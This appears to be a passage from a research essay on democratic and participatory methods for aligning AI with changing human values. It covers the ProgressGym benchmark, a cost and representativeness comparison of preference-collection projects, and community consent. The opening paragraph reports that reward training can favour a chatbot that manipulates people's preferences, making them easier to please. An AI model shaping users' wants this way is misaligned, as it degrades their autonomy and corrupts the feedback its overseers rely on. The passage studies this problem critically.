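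Carroll, Foote and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They show that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing what people want. For instance, a chatbot could score well by making people easier to please. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment that allow preferences to change. Each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful.

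*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which has the same lead author as the later *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, uses historical text to develop and test methods for handling values that change over time. Its 18 language models represent nine centuries, from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. One test checks whether a method can keep up as values change from century to century, and another checks whether it can predict the next change. The third test is the closest to the human–model loop, because the AI system also influences the simulated people it learns from.

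The project provides two kinds of method as starting points. Lifelong methods keep updating a model as new preferences arrive, while extrapolative methods project past changes forward. If average opinion on what Marta owes her father went from 5.0 to 5.4 to 5.8, a simple extrapolation would predict 6.2. Extrapolating could keep a model from holding people to old views, but it would be harmful if chatbots had caused the last increase, because the method would treat their influence as a trend and extend it. The historical models represent the people whose writing survived, so doing well on these tests wouldn't show that a method follows the moral views of a whole society.

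### Cost, representativeness and influence

The projects differ in whom they leave out and in how much of the work a model does.

| Project | Cost or size | Who is missing | How a model can influence the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 people, about 34 votes each | people unfamiliar with generative AI | it interprets the rules during training |
| PRISM | about £16,000 in wages | people who don't speak English | 21 models write the answers |
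| Community Alignment | $28 to $90 an hour for 3,603 people | people outside five countries | it writes the answers |
| OpenAI's exercise | about 1,000 people, up to 20 prompts each | people who can't read English | it writes answers and helps to draft rules |
| Swiss charter | 163 people | most of the public, when the charter was drafted | it judges answers by the charter |

The PRISM figure is 1,500 people multiplied by an average of 70 minutes at £9 an hour, and it leaves out staff and platform fees. Even if the full cost were ten times as high, a large AI company could repeat the exercise every year. Cost is a more serious obstacle for small communities and for anyone who wants people to write at length under supervision. None of these projects collects much moral argument that people wrote before seeing a model's answers. A project could collect it by having people first write their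 own view of Marta's duty, then rate a set of answers that includes some written by participants.

### Who decides, and who can refuse

Organisers make many important choices before anyone votes, including whom to invite, which questions to ask and how much agreement a rule needs. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can give the first organisers a democratic mandate, because the process that would grant it doesn't exist yet. They ask each project to state how much power it gives participants, from consultation that the organiser may ignore to binding control. OpenAI's exercise was a consultation, because its staff decided which changes to adopt. This matters for public trust. In Anthropic's survey, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts.

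Payment also affects who takes part. An unpaid project will mostly hear from people with time to spare, who are unlikely to include a daughter who nurses her father all day. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the writers of a model's training data even conservative wages would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself, though most of these writers receive nothing. Higher pay may also attract people who let a chatbot do the work, so it needs supervision or checks.

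The case for letting communities refuse is strongest when a company wants their testimony for a product they won't control. But if they refuse, models will still answer questions about them using text from outsiders and other models. Refusal can also silence people within the community, if elders decline on behalf of daughters who want to be heard. Individual consent would let those daughters take part. A licence covering one model at a time would let anyone withdraw before the next round of training, though their testimony would still influence the existing model.
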